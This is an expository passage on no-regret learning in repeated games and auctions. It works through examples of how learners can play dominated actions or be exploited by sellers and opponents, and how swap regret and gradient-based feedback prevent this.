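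Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, proved that for any coarse correlated equilibrium of any two-player game, there are two no-regret algorithms whose joint play converges to it. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, showed that two no-regret learners can choose dominated actions in every round, even in games that economists and computer scientists regard as well behaved.

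The first example amounts to two drivers choosing between two roads. A driver alone on a road has a cost of 1, and drivers who share a road have a cost of 2 each. A driver can also pay a toll of ε that buys nothing, so paying it is strictly dominated. Suppose the drivers take different roads, swap roads every round, and always pay the toll. Each then has a cost of 1 + ε per round. A driver who stuck to one road without paying the toll would have shared it half the time, at an average cost of 1.5. So with any toll below 0.5, regret is negative in the long run.

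In the second example, two players compete for two prizes worth 1 each, and a player gets a prize only if the other doesn't claim it. Each player could also take a private bonus of ε without giving anything up, but never does. By taking turns with the prizes, each player earns 1 a round, while the best fixed action would have earned 0.5 + ε a round, including the bonus.

Both are smooth games, a class in which a general inequality limits how bad coarse correlated equilibria can be for the players as a group. For congestion games of the first kind, total cost is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. With a toll of 0.1, the drivers' total cost is 2.2 and the minimum is 2, which is well within that limit. A guarantee on total cost limits the damage from dominated choices, but players can still make them.

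Piliouras and colleagues build the algorithms as follows. Each player stores a timetable of its own actions, two rounds long in these examples, together with the costs that all its actions should have in each round if the other player keeps to the timetable. Then, in every round, the player

1. plays the scheduled action;
2. observes what each of its actions would have cost;
3. continues if these costs match the stored ones, and otherwise switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm, started from scratch.

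While the costs match, a driver's regret never exceeds ε. After a driver switches to the standard algorithm, regret grows no faster than that algorithm's, apart from the cost of the mismatched round. So each driver's algorithm is a no-regret learner against any opponent. When the two algorithms play each other, neither driver switches, so both pay the toll every round.

Their record of play approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, which researchers usually take as a sign of very efficient learning. Here the rate arises only because the two halves of the timetable are out of balance by at most one round. Brown and colleagues' earlier construction is similar, but its players tolerate departures as long as their number grows more slowly than T. They also use increasingly long timetables to approximate equilibria whose probabilities are not simple fractions.

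The two stored timetables have to fit together, so whoever wrote them knew the game and deliberately picked a bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues call the algorithms "adversarially selected" in their theorem. The threat of switching does not sustain the arrangement, though it would between two players who punish each other for cheating. If one driver stopped paying the toll, the other driver's costs would not change, so the only effect would be to save the first driver ε a round.

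The construction shows that the no-regret property alone does not rule out playing dominated actions, so one has to look at the algorithm to rule it out. It does not show that no-regret learners tend to play such actions.

### Which algorithms stop on their own

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk identified a large class that does stop. Its best-known member is Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching. The player computes the regret for each action, which is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing that action, and then plays the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. Other members use different proportions but also play only actions with positive regret whenever there are any.

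The reason they abandon dominated actions takes a few lines. Suppose b always pays at least δ more than a. Then the average regret for b is at least δ higher than the average regret for a, so if a has positive regret, b's regret is above δ. But the no-regret guarantee eventually brings every average regret below δ. From then on a cannot have positive regret, and the player never chooses it again. (A player with no positive regrets repeats some default action. If that action is dominated, repeating it soon gives a better action positive regret.)

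In the game of letters and copies, this happens immediately. If both players start with A⁻, each then has a regret of 0.1 for A, zero for A⁻ and negative regret for the other two actions. A regret-matching player therefore chooses A in round 2. If both players use regret matching, they play A from then on.

Mean-based learners also give up dominated actions, though more gradually. After t rounds an action that another beats by δ trails the best action by at least δt. Once that exceeds γT, a mean-based learner plays it with probability at most γ. The expected number of dominated plays is therefore at most about

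γT/δ + γT

which is a vanishing share of T, because γ shrinks as the horizon grows. The argument also covers an action that only a mixture dominates, since the best single action has at least as high a total as any mixture. In their main text Brown and colleagues write that mean-based learners never play dominated strategies. Their proof establishes only that such plays are a vanishing share.

In every round, A⁻ falls another 0.1 behind A, and B⁻ another 0.1 behind B, whatever the other player does. The probability that exponential weights plays a copy therefore follows the same formula as in the earlier two-action example. With a learning rate of 0.033, the probabilities add up to about 210 copies in 10,000 rounds, with almost none after the first 2,000.

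We can't quite put the fault on the definition alone and treat the algorithms people use as fine. Online gradient descent, a standard no-regret learner, is neither mean-based nor in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's class. In each round, it adds each action's payoff, multiplied by a small step size, to that action's probability. It then subtracts the same amount from each result and sets any negative ones to zero, so that the probabilities are valid again. Brown and colleagues point out that such algorithms are more forgetful than mean-based ones, which lets them adapt faster when payoffs change.

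In this game, a gradient learner can forget that A is better than A⁻. Suppose a learner with a step of 0.01 faces an opponent that plays A for 120 rounds, then B for 120 rounds, and so on. During a block of A, the learner's probability of playing A grows relative to that of A⁻ by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per round. By the end of the block, the learner has dropped B and B⁻ entirely and the gap between A and A⁻ is 0.12, so it plays A with probability 56 percent and A⁻ with probability 44 percent. In the next block both probabilities fall to zero, which erases the gap, so the learner favors neither action when the opponent returns to A.

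Over the whole run, the learner plays a copy in about 40 percent of rounds. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the learner then uses a smaller step and the opponent can lengthen its blocks in proportion. The learner's average regret still goes to zero, since a fixed letter matches the opponent only half the time. Exponential weights would make its 210 or so mistakes against the same opponent, because the long memory that caused the trouble in the diamond game here keeps the full record of A beating A⁻ in every round.

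### Swap regret rules it out

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action, so it detects dominated choices that external regret misses. In the original example, replacing A⁻ with A and B⁻ with B gains 0.1 in every round, so after 1,000 rounds each player has a swap regret of 100 and an external regret of −400.

The general bound follows in the same way. Suppose b pays at least δ more than a whatever happens, and the learner played a in n rounds. Replacing a with b, and leaving every other action alone, would have gained at least δn. Swap regret is the largest gain from any such rule, so δn can't exceed it, and

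number of plays of a ≤ swap regret / δ

If several actions are dominated, one rule can replace all of them at once, so the same bound holds for their combined number of plays, with δ as the smallest margin. The inequality holds for every sequence of play, so it also holds in expectation for a learner that randomizes, and against any opponent, whether or not the opponent is learning.

Suppose a learner's swap regret is at most 200 after 10,000 rounds and grows like the square root of the number of rounds, a rate the standard algorithms achieve. In the game with ε = 0.1, the learner plays copies in at most 2,000 of those rounds, or 20 percent. Over a million rounds, it plays them at most 20,000 times, or 2 percent. A small margin makes the bound weak for a long time, although each mistake also loses little payoff.

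If only a mixture of actions dominates a, the proof needs another step, because a swap rule replaces a with a single action. Suppose the mixture's expected payoff is at least δ higher than a's in every round, and the learner played a in n rounds. Each action in the mixture would have produced some total gain if the learner had played it instead of a in those rounds. The average of these gains, weighted by the mixture's probabilities, is at least δn, so replacing a with at least one of these actions gains at least δn. The bound is therefore the same as before.

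Brown and colleagues give a small game where this matters. The learner has three actions and the opponent has two:

| Learner's payoff | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither action 1 nor action 2 strictly dominates action 3, because each only ties with it in one column. A coin flip between them earns half a point more than action 3 in both columns. Now let play alternate: the opponent plays 1 while the learner plays 3, and then both play 2. The learner averages 0.5, exactly what it would have earned by always playing 1 or always playing 2, so its external regret is zero although half its choices are dominated. Its swap regret is T/2, since playing 1 in place of 3 would have gained a full point each time. (The opponent, whose payoffs the table leaves out, earns 2 a round this way and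 could earn no more than about 1 against a mean-based learner.)

Both versions of the proof use a rule that changes only the dominated action. Guarantees that don't cover such rules can allow dominated actions. Researchers have proposed some guarantees between external and swap regret, partly because gradient descent satisfies them automatically. Piliouras and colleagues tested one, called semicoarse correlated equilibrium, in a game with actions A, A⁻ and C, where A⁻ always pays 0.2 less than A. The players both choose A 40 percent of the time, both choose A⁻ 20 percent, and both choose C the remaining 40 percent.

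Replacing A⁻ with A would gain 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a round, but that replacement alone is not on the concept's list of changes. The list does include exchanging A and A⁻, which gains the same 0.04 but loses 0.08 by turning A into A⁻. It also includes replacing A⁻ with a coin flip between A and C, which gains 0.02 when the coin picks A and loses 0.08 when it picks C. Every change on the list lowers the payoff, so the play counts as an equilibrium even though a fifth of its weight is on a dominated outcome.

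Low full swap regret is harder to guarantee when there are many actions. Newer algorithms avoid much of that difficulty, but Piliouras and colleagues note that they need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to bring average swap regret down to ε (here a target accuracy, not a penalty). If the only worry is dominated actions and the payoffs are known, deleting those actions in advance is far easier. Once A⁻ and B⁻ are deleted, the players in the original game can alternate between A and B as much as they like and earn 1 every round. Guaranteeing low swap regret is worth the effort when nobody knows beforehand which actions are dominated, or when an opponent may try to exploit the learner.

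## A buyer that learns to pay more than the item is worth to it

A seller who knows how a buyer learns can profit by giving things away at first and overcharging later. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, worked out how much this can earn. In their example, a seller offers the same buyer one item in each of T rounds. The item's value to the buyer varies independently from round to round. Half the time it is 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The buyer knows the value before bidding, but the seller knows only the probabilities.

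A rational buyer who faces a fixed price buys whenever the item is worth at least that much. The item always sells at a price of 1/4, sells half the time at 1/2 and sells a quarter of the time at 1, so each of these prices earns the seller T/4 over the T rounds. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no other way of selling one item to one rational buyer earns more than the best fixed price. In Hartline's terms, the revenue per round from that price is the game's Stackelberg value, the most the seller can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy to which the buyer then best responds. The item is worth 1/2 on average, so getting it in every round is worth T/2 to the buyer.

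Now suppose the buyer runs a separate copy of a mean-based learner for each of the three values. Each copy keeps a running total of what every bid would have earned at that copy's value and nearly always makes the bid with the highest total.

### Free first, then expensive

The seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A buyer who bids 0 gets nothing and pays nothing. A buyer who bids 1 gets the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. The seller does not announce the price in advance. The running total for a bid of 1 then develops as follows:

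| Value | Total after T/2 rounds | Change per round after that | Total reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | T/8 | −3/4 | at round 2T/3 |
| 1/2 | T/4 | −1/2 | at round T |
| 1 | T/2 | 0 | never |

The total for a bid of 0 is always zero, so each copy goes on bidding 1 until its own total for that bid has fallen to zero. (Exponential weights switches gradually, but this changes the revenue only by an amount of order √T.)

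From round T/2 to round 2T/3, the buyer pays 1 in every round, whatever the item is worth to it. That earns the seller T/6. In the remaining T/3 rounds, the buyer pays only when the value is 1/2 or 1, which happens half the time, so the seller earns another T/6. The total is T/3, or 400 over 1,200 rounds, compared with 300 from the best fixed price.

In the second half, the buyer keeps accepting trades that lose money. From round 601 to round 800, it pays 1 whenever the item is worth 1/4 to it, losing 3/4 each time. If the seller announced the price beforehand, no belief could justify these purchases, because the seller fixed the whole price schedule in advance and refusing to buy would not change any later price.

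When the price is not announced, a belief about prices can justify the buyer's bids. At a value of 1/4, bidding 1 is worthwhile if the chance of a free item is at least 3/4. The buyer stops bidding 1 at this value after 800 rounds, when exactly 600, or 3/4, have been free. At a value of 1/2 the required chance is 1/2, and the share of free rounds falls to that level at round 1,200. So the buyer acts like a Bayesian who is certain that every price is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Those beliefs are coherent, but they rule out a seller who raises the price on purpose.

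The no-regret guarantee holds throughout. At values of 1/4 and 1/2, the buyer ends with a total of zero, and neither fixed bid would have earned more. External regret compares the buyer only with fixed bids, so it leaves out the rule "bid 1 until the price goes up". Over 1,200 rounds, that rule would have earned at least 300 in expectation, while the buyer earned 150.

The guarantee does limit the seller. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* that a buyer can always bid 0, so a no-regret buyer's average loss per round must shrink to zero. The seller's revenue is the value the buyer receives minus the buyer's gain, so on average it cannot stay above the buyer's whole value, though the buyer may gain nothing from trading.

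### Taking almost the whole value

Braverman and colleagues proved that, for any fixed share below 100 percent, a seller can extract that share of a mean-based buyer's whole value, up to an amount that vanishes as a fraction of T. In the example, the seller can extract almost T/2. The seller does not need to know the probabilities of the different values.

The trick is to stagger the free and expensive periods. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and 22 options, each with its own bid:

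- Option 1 is free for 1,000 rounds and costs 1 from then on.
- Option 2 opens when option 1 becomes expensive. It is free for 900 rounds and then costs 1.
- Option 3 opens when option 2 becomes expensive and is free for 810 rounds, and so on, with each free period 10 percent shorter than the one before.

At a value of 1/4, option 1 has a total of 250 when its free period ends. It then loses 3/4 per round while option 2 gains 1/4, so the gap closes by 1 per round. The buyer therefore pays 1 per round for 250 rounds before it switches to option 2, which is free for another 650 rounds. When option 2 becomes expensive, the buyer pays 1 per round for 225 rounds and then gets the item free for 585.

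At a value of 1/2, the gap is twice as large, so the buyer pays for twice as many rounds before each switch. At a value of 1, it never leaves option 1. The buyer thus pays 1 in a share of rounds roughly equal to its value, so the average price is also roughly equal to its value. A buyer that always followed the highest total would pay about 4,500 of its 5,000 in expected value, while the best fixed price would earn the seller 2,500. With shorter free periods and more options, the seller gets closer to 5,000.

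### A buyer that never overbids

Both schemes get the buyer to overbid, or bid more than the item is worth to it. In an ordinary first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, overbidding is dominated by bidding the true value, because a buyer that overbids loses money whenever it wins, while one that bids its true value never loses money. Overbidding is not dominated in these schemes, because only a high bid gets the buyer the free items.

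Suppose the seller must use an auction in which overbidding is dominated, and the buyer deletes all overbids before it starts learning. The seller can still earn more than it would from the best fixed price by running a first-price auction and lowering the minimum bid over time. In the example, the minimum is 1/2 for the first T/3 rounds and 1/4 after that.

- At a value of 1/4, the buyer bids 1/4 and wins in the last 2T/3 rounds. This value comes up half the time, so the seller earns T/12.
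- At a value of 1/2, the buyer pays 1/2 for T/3 rounds and then switches to 1/4. This also earns the seller T/12.
- At a value of 1, the buyer pays 1/2 in every round, which earns the seller T/8.

The total is 7T/24, or 350 over 1,200 rounds. To break ties in its favor, the seller charges very slightly less than the bid. The buyer never buys at a loss here, but at a value of 1 it pays twice what it needs to for two thirds of the game. After t rounds, a bid of 1/2 has a total of t/2, and a bid of 1/4 has a total of 3/4 × (t − T/3). The lower bid earns more per round once the minimum has fallen, but its total catches up only in the last round.

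A seller could not do this to a rational buyer. The buyer gets the item every time at either value, but it pays an average of 1/3 when its value is 1/2 and an average of 1/2 when its value is 1. A rational buyer with a value of 1 would act as if its value were 1/2 and pay the lower price.

Braverman and colleagues found the limit on revenue in this setting by solving a linear program. Let qᵢ be the probability of value vᵢ, xᵢ the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the item at that value, and uᵢ its average gain per round at that value. The seller maximizes

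Σᵢ qᵢ (vᵢxᵢ − uᵢ)

subject to uᵢ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, and, for every value vⱼ lower than vᵢ,

uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ) xⱼ

The last constraint comes from the no-regret guarantee. A buyer with value vᵢ could have bid vⱼ in every round. That bid never costs more than vⱼ, so the buyer would have gained at least vᵢ − vⱼ from each win. The bid would also have won at least a share xⱼ of the rounds, because the buyer never bids above vⱼ when its value is vⱼ, and lower bids win no more often than higher ones. If the seller could let lower bids win where higher ones lose, it could again take almost the whole value, even from a buyer that never overbids.

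With a rational buyer, the right-hand side of the constraint would also include uⱼ, because the buyer could copy everything it does at value vⱼ, including the times it pays less than vⱼ. The no-regret guarantee covers only fixed bids, so the constraint omits uⱼ, and the seller can exploit that omission.

In the example, suppose the seller always sells when the buyer's value is 1/2 or 1, and sells in a share x of the rounds where it is 1/4. The buyer must then keep a surplus per round of at least x/4 when its value is 1/2, and at least the larger of 3x/4 and 1/2 when its value is 1. Revenue per round is 1/4 + x/16 for x up to 2/3 and falls after that. The maximum is 7/24, at x = 2/3, so the seller cannot do better than the falling minimum bid.

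For other distributions the gap can be much larger. Suppose the value is at least z with probability 1/z, for every z from 1 to a cap H. Then every fixed price from 1 to H earns an average of 1 per round, while the buyer's average value is about ln H and the linear program's answer grows like ln ln H. As H increases, the seller can therefore beat the best fixed price by an arbitrarily large factor, even though the share of the buyer's value it can take shrinks toward zero.

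Braverman and colleagues left open whether a buyer might ever gain from being exploitable. The example suggests that it can. The buyer keeps T/6 when the minimum bid falls, compared with T/8 at a fixed price of 1/2 and T/4 at a fixed price of 1/4. The two fixed prices earn the seller the same amount, but 1/2 would be the seller's only best fixed price if a value of 1/2 were slightly more likely and a value of 1/4 slightly less. Both sides would then earn more with the exploitable learner than at a fixed price of 1/2, because the buyer also gets the item when its value is low.

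### Learning from how it would have bid at a lower value

In the original auction, which gave the item away and then charged 1, the learner for value 1/2 ended with a total payoff of zero. If it had imitated the learner for value 1/4 and stopped at round 2T/3, its total would have been T/6. Braverman and colleagues' repaired algorithm builds this comparison into the learning. The buyer still runs one no-regret learner for each value, but each learner can also choose to "bid as I would at value v′" for any lower value v′. The learner for v′ then chooses the bid, and may itself defer to a still lower value. Only the learner for the actual value records the payoff.

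This learner has no regret about not acting as if its value were lower. This corresponds to the condition, in an auction for rational buyers, that no buyer gains by reporting a lower value. The seller could therefore average what the learner receives and pays at each value, adjust these averages slightly for the remaining regret, and offer them as a menu to a rational buyer in a one-time sale. By Myerson's theorem, the seller cannot earn more from that menu than from the best fixed price. So the seller's total in the example is at most T/4 plus a term that grows more slowly than T.

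The protection greatly increases regret when the value can be any number in a range, because the buyer has to round it to one of a finite list of values. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, calculate that regret over T auctions then grows like T^(7/8) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, regret over 100 million auctions is 10 million instead of 10,000.

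Braverman and colleagues defend the ordinary learner's behavior by arguing that the buyer cannot know that the high price will last. For all the buyer knows, the expensive rounds are an anomaly and free items will soon return. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, since the buyer's bids fit a coherent belief, but it is a weaker defense of the choice of algorithm. The repaired learner does not know the seller's plan either, and it avoids the trap while still having no regret. A buyer that knows it is dealing with a profit-seeking seller also has a reason to doubt that prices are random draws.

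The seller may well know the algorithm, too. Kumar and colleagues point out that advertisers take part in millions of automated auctions, often with bidding software that the advertising platform supplies. An advertiser with a mean-based bidding tool may gain by reporting false values to it. In the example, suppose the advertiser had reported 1/4 whenever the item was worth 1/2. The tool would then have stopped buying at that value after round 2T/3, saving the advertiser 1/2 in a quarter of the last T/3 rounds, or T/24 in total.

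### Several buyers and first-price auctions

With several buyers, taking the whole value is harder, because the seller also has to give the item to whichever buyer values it most. Cai and colleagues showed that a seller can still do it if all the buyers are mean-based and their values come independently from the same distribution. Their auction runs in phases, with a different bid intended for each possible value:

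1. In the first half of a phase, the winner pays the second-highest value that the bids indicate. This makes the intended bid the most profitable one, so its running total climbs above the others.
2. In the second half, the seller adds surcharges that use up the gains from the first half.
3. The next phase moves each value to a new intended bid.

The paper calls the auction too impractical to guide real sellers. If the buyers never overbid, the natural extensions of the linear program allow outcomes that no auction can produce, and a first-price auction with a falling minimum bid is no longer always best. However, if every buyer uses a version of the repaired algorithm, the seller's average revenue cannot stay above that of Myerson's optimal auction.

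A rival bidder can also exploit a learner. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, studied a learner and a rival who knows its algorithm. If the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, being mean-based does no harm, because the rival earns no more on average than it could by committing to a strategy in advance. If the value is private and changes every round, the rival can earn far more than that. In their construction, the rival's own value is 1 and the learner's possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 2^m, with low values much rarer than most of the high ones. The rival bids 0 for roughly the first half of the game, and the learner, which wins ties, learns to bid 0 as well. The rival then begins to outbid it. The lower its value, the longer the learner keeps bidding 0, which makes up for the rarity of low values. The rival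 therefore earns a similar small amount from nearly every value, whereas a strategy fixed in advance can do well against essentially only one, so the rival's total is higher by a factor proportional to m.

Competition between learners can protect the seller. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) studies bidders with fixed values who never overbid and all have low swap regret. With k + 1 evenly spaced bids from 0 to 1, the seller's average revenue eventually reaches at least the second-highest value minus about 3/k. The paper's bound guarantees revenue within a further ε of that level after a number of rounds of order k⁵/ε². For k = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 trillion rounds, ignoring constant factors, though the paper's simulations converged faster than the analysis suggests.

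Recent work has found a much less demanding way for bidders to avoid exploitation than the 2017 repair. Kumar and colleagues describe a bidding strategy by how often it makes each bid, with higher bids going to higher values. After each round, they use gradient ascent to shift these frequencies in the direction that would have improved that round's payoff. The bidder's regret grows only like √T, and the seller earns at most order √T more than the best fixed price would bring in. Kumar and colleagues credited this partly to the algorithm's short memory, which was a weakness in the game of letters.

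But a short memory is not necessary. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, and Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, independently showed that any no-regret algorithm, including exponential weights, works if its feedback consists of these gradients instead of the payoffs of individual bids.

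The proof considers each round of a first-price auction separately. Let q be the probability that the buyer wins, and v the lowest value at which it bids enough to win. Posting a price of v would have earned the seller qv, which is at most the best fixed-price revenue. Anything the buyer pays beyond qv equals the amount by which, according to the gradient, it would have done better to bid 0 at every value. If the buyer has low regret on the gradients, these amounts add up to at most its regret bound, so the seller's total revenue exceeds the best fixed-price revenue by at most the same bound.

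In the original auction, this changes what happens at round 2T/3. A single learner now chooses how often to bid 1, starting with the highest values. Its feedback for bidding 1 is the lowest value at which it still does so, minus the price. In the first half, when the item is free, that value is 1/4, so the total feedback climbs to T/8. The total then falls by 3/4 per round and reaches zero at round 2T/3, as before. The learner then stops bidding 1 when the value is 1/4. Because its total is already near zero, losses at a value of 1/2 soon make it stop there too. For the last T/3 rounds it buys only when the item is worth 1. The seller earns T/6 before round 2T/3 and T/12 after it, for a total of T/4, the same as with the best fixed price.

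Zhao's result also covers several bidders and auctions whose rules change every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. Cai, Luo and their coauthors extend their result to a buyer that has to estimate the distribution of its own values. They also show that ordinary low regret cannot replace low regret on the gradients, even in a first-price auction. In their example, the buyer's regret is negative and the seller still earns more than the best fixed price would bring, by an amount proportional to T.

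## A three-action game in which an opponent profits, and how swap regret prevents it

The sellers in these auctions exploited buyers with private values, but an opponent can also exploit a mean-based learner that has nothing to hide. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found a game where this happens with only three actions for the learner and two for the opponent. The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell, and ε is a small positive number:

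| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. Committing to a strategy in advance does not achieve this often enough to be profitable. Suppose the opponent announces that it will play Bottom with probability q in every round, and the learner best-responds:

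- If q is below ε/(1 + ε), the learner plays Left and the opponent earns 0.
- If q is between ε/(1 + ε) and 1/2, the learner plays Right and the opponent earns 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 on average, which is at most 0.
- If q is above 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the opponent loses 2.

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Against a mean-based learner, the opponent can do much better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. Let ε be 0.1 and the horizon 10,000 rounds, and suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest running total:

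| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

In the first half, Left gains 0.1 per round and leads. Once the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, but its lead lasts for another 500 rounds. The learner then moves to Right and stays there until the end, because Mid has not yet recovered the 5,000 it lost in the first half. The opponent earns nothing in the first 5,500 rounds and 2 in each of the last 4,500, or 9,000 in total. In general it earns (1 − ε)T.

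Exponential weights switches more gradually, and early in the game it often plays Right against Top, where the opponent loses 2 each time. With the best fixed learning rate for these payoffs, about 0.015, the opponent still earns about 7,850.

Right is the best reply to an opponent that plays Bottom between 1/11 and 1/2 of the time. Bottom's share of the record is 1/11 after round 5,500 and rises to 1/2 after round 10,000, so Right is the best reply to the record throughout this period. But the opponent plays Bottom in every one of these rounds. Like the overcharged buyer's bids, the learner's choices fit a coherent but mistaken belief, and none of them is dominated.

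The learner has zero external regret. It gained 500 from Left in the first half, lost 500 from Left after the switch and earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 4,500. But Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 4,500 rounds in which the learner played Right. The learner's swap regret is the gain from replacing Right with Mid in those rounds, which is 4,500, or nearly T/2. External regret does not include this gain because a player who always chose Mid would also have lost 1 in every round of the first half.

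Brown and colleagues showed that a linear program gives the most an opponent can earn per round, in the long run, against any no-regret learner. In this game the maximum is 22/21, or about 1.05. The simple plan of playing Top and then Bottom earns 0.9, which is most of that maximum.

### Why low swap regret limits the opponent

Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it starts playing Right, the record for Right is empty, and each round adds −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right to that record. Mid immediately has the highest total, so the learner soon stops playing Right, and the opponent then loses 2 per round.

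Deng and colleagues proved that the same protection exists in every finite two-player game. If the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value V per round in the long run. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Sort the rounds into groups according to the action b that the learner played. Within each group, calculate how often the opponent played each of its actions.
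2. If b is a best reply to those frequencies, the opponent's average payoff in the group is at most V, because V is the most it can earn from any strategy to which the learner best-responds.
3. If b falls short of a best reply by r_b per round, the opponent may earn more than V, but at most V + C·r_b, where the constant C depends only on the game's payoffs.
4. Replacing each b with the best reply for its group would gain the learner r_b in every round of that group. Added up over all rounds, these gains are the learner's swap regret.

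Therefore

opponent's total ≤ VT + C × swap regret

The third step comes from Hartline. The most an opponent can earn while keeping b within r of a best reply is the value of a linear program, which rises with r at no more than some finite rate. (Deng and colleagues' proof treats the smallest nonzero shortfall as fixed, although it could shrink as T grows.) In the three-action game, V is 0 and C is 2, so an opponent can earn at most twice the learner's swap regret. The opponent above reached this limit exactly, earning 9,000 against a swap regret of 4,500.

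A learner with low swap regret may still not do well. Deng and colleagues showed that an opponent can secure almost V per round against any no-regret learner by playing close to its Stackelberg strategy in every round, provided that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. V is never lower than what the opponent would earn in a Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher. So low swap regret stops the opponent from gaining by changing its strategy over time, but the opponent can still gain by committing to one strategy from the start.

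With only two actions, low external regret is enough to guarantee low swap regret. Apart from leaving everything unchanged, there are three replacement rules: always play action 1, always play action 2, or exchange the two. The first changes only the rounds in which the learner played 2, and the second changes only the rounds in which it played 1. Exchanging the actions makes both sets of changes, so its gain is the sum of the other two gains. So if external regret is at most R, where R ≥ 0, swap regret is at most 2R.

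Low external regret is also enough in constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The learner earns nearly as much as the best reply to the opponent's overall frequencies would have earned. The opponent therefore earns about what it would have earned by announcing those frequencies, which is at most V.

The protection can take a long time to arrive, because C may be very large. Hartline gives an example in which the opponent's payoff again comes first:

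| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Opponent plays Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0 because a learner that best-responds plays Right whenever the opponent plays Up with positive probability. But when the learner plays Left against Up, it loses only ε and the opponent gains 1, so C is 1/ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the opponent always plays Up. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights with the best fixed learning rate plays Left about 2,560 times. The opponent earns about 0.26 per round, while the learner loses only about 26 points in total. Over a million rounds, the opponent's average falls to about 0.03.

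Low swap regret is also necessary to prevent this kind of exploitation in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm with N actions has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent can earn VT + R/2 against it. So an algorithm whose swap regret grows in proportion to T always has some game in which an opponent can keep beating the Stackelberg value. The hard part of the proof is making the exploitation profitable without also raising V. Their game gives the opponent 2^N actions, or 1,024 for a learner with ten, and the games a learner actually plays may offer nothing to exploit.

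### Building a learner with low swap regret

The standard method comes from Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*. It turns any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret by running N copies of it, one for each action. Copy i is responsible for finding the best replacement for action i. In each round:

1. Each copy i recommends a probability distribution over all N actions. Let q_ij be the probability it gives to action j.
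2. The learner finds probabilities p₁, ..., p_N such that p_j = Σᵢ pᵢ q_ij for every action j.
3. It draws its action from these probabilities.
4. After seeing the payoffs, it multiplies all of them by pᵢ and passes the result to copy i.

By the equation in the second step, drawing action j directly with probability p_j is equivalent to picking copy i with probability pᵢ and drawing an action from that copy's recommendation. For example, suppose there are two actions, and copy 1 recommends (0.9, 0.1) while copy 2 recommends (0.3, 0.7). Then p is (0.75, 0.25), because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Such probabilities always exist, because the long-run frequencies of a process that jumps from action i to action j with probability q_ij satisfy the equation.

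The proof adds up the copies' guarantees. On its share of the payoffs, copy i earns at least what any fixed action f(i) would have earned, minus the copy's external regret. Because of the equation, the copies' earnings add up to exactly what the learner earned. The fixed actions' earnings add up to what the learner would have earned by replacing every i with f(i). So swap regret is at most the sum of the N external regrets.

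The copies share the T rounds, so their total regret is of order √(TN ln N). It would be of order N√(T ln N) if each copy's regret were of order √(T ln N). Blum and Mansour also proved that an opponent who adapts to the learner can force swap regret of order √(TN), so the method is close to the best possible for a learner whose regret depends on the actions it actually draws.

The price is a longer wait. Hartline states bounds on average regret of 2√(ln N / T) for external regret and 2√(N ln N / T) for swap regret, so swap regret takes N times as many rounds to reach the same level:

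| Actions | Target for average regret | Rounds, external regret | Rounds, swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 921 | 9,210 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,763 | 2.8 million |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92,100 | 921,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 276,000 | 276 million |

The learner also needs more computation. With 1,000 actions it keeps a million weights and solves a system of 1,000 equations in every round.

In the three-action game, the learner's payoffs span a range of 2, so its swap regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 726. An opponent can then earn at most about 1,450, compared with about 7,850 against exponential weights. Over a million rounds, the opponent can earn an average of at most 0.015 per round.

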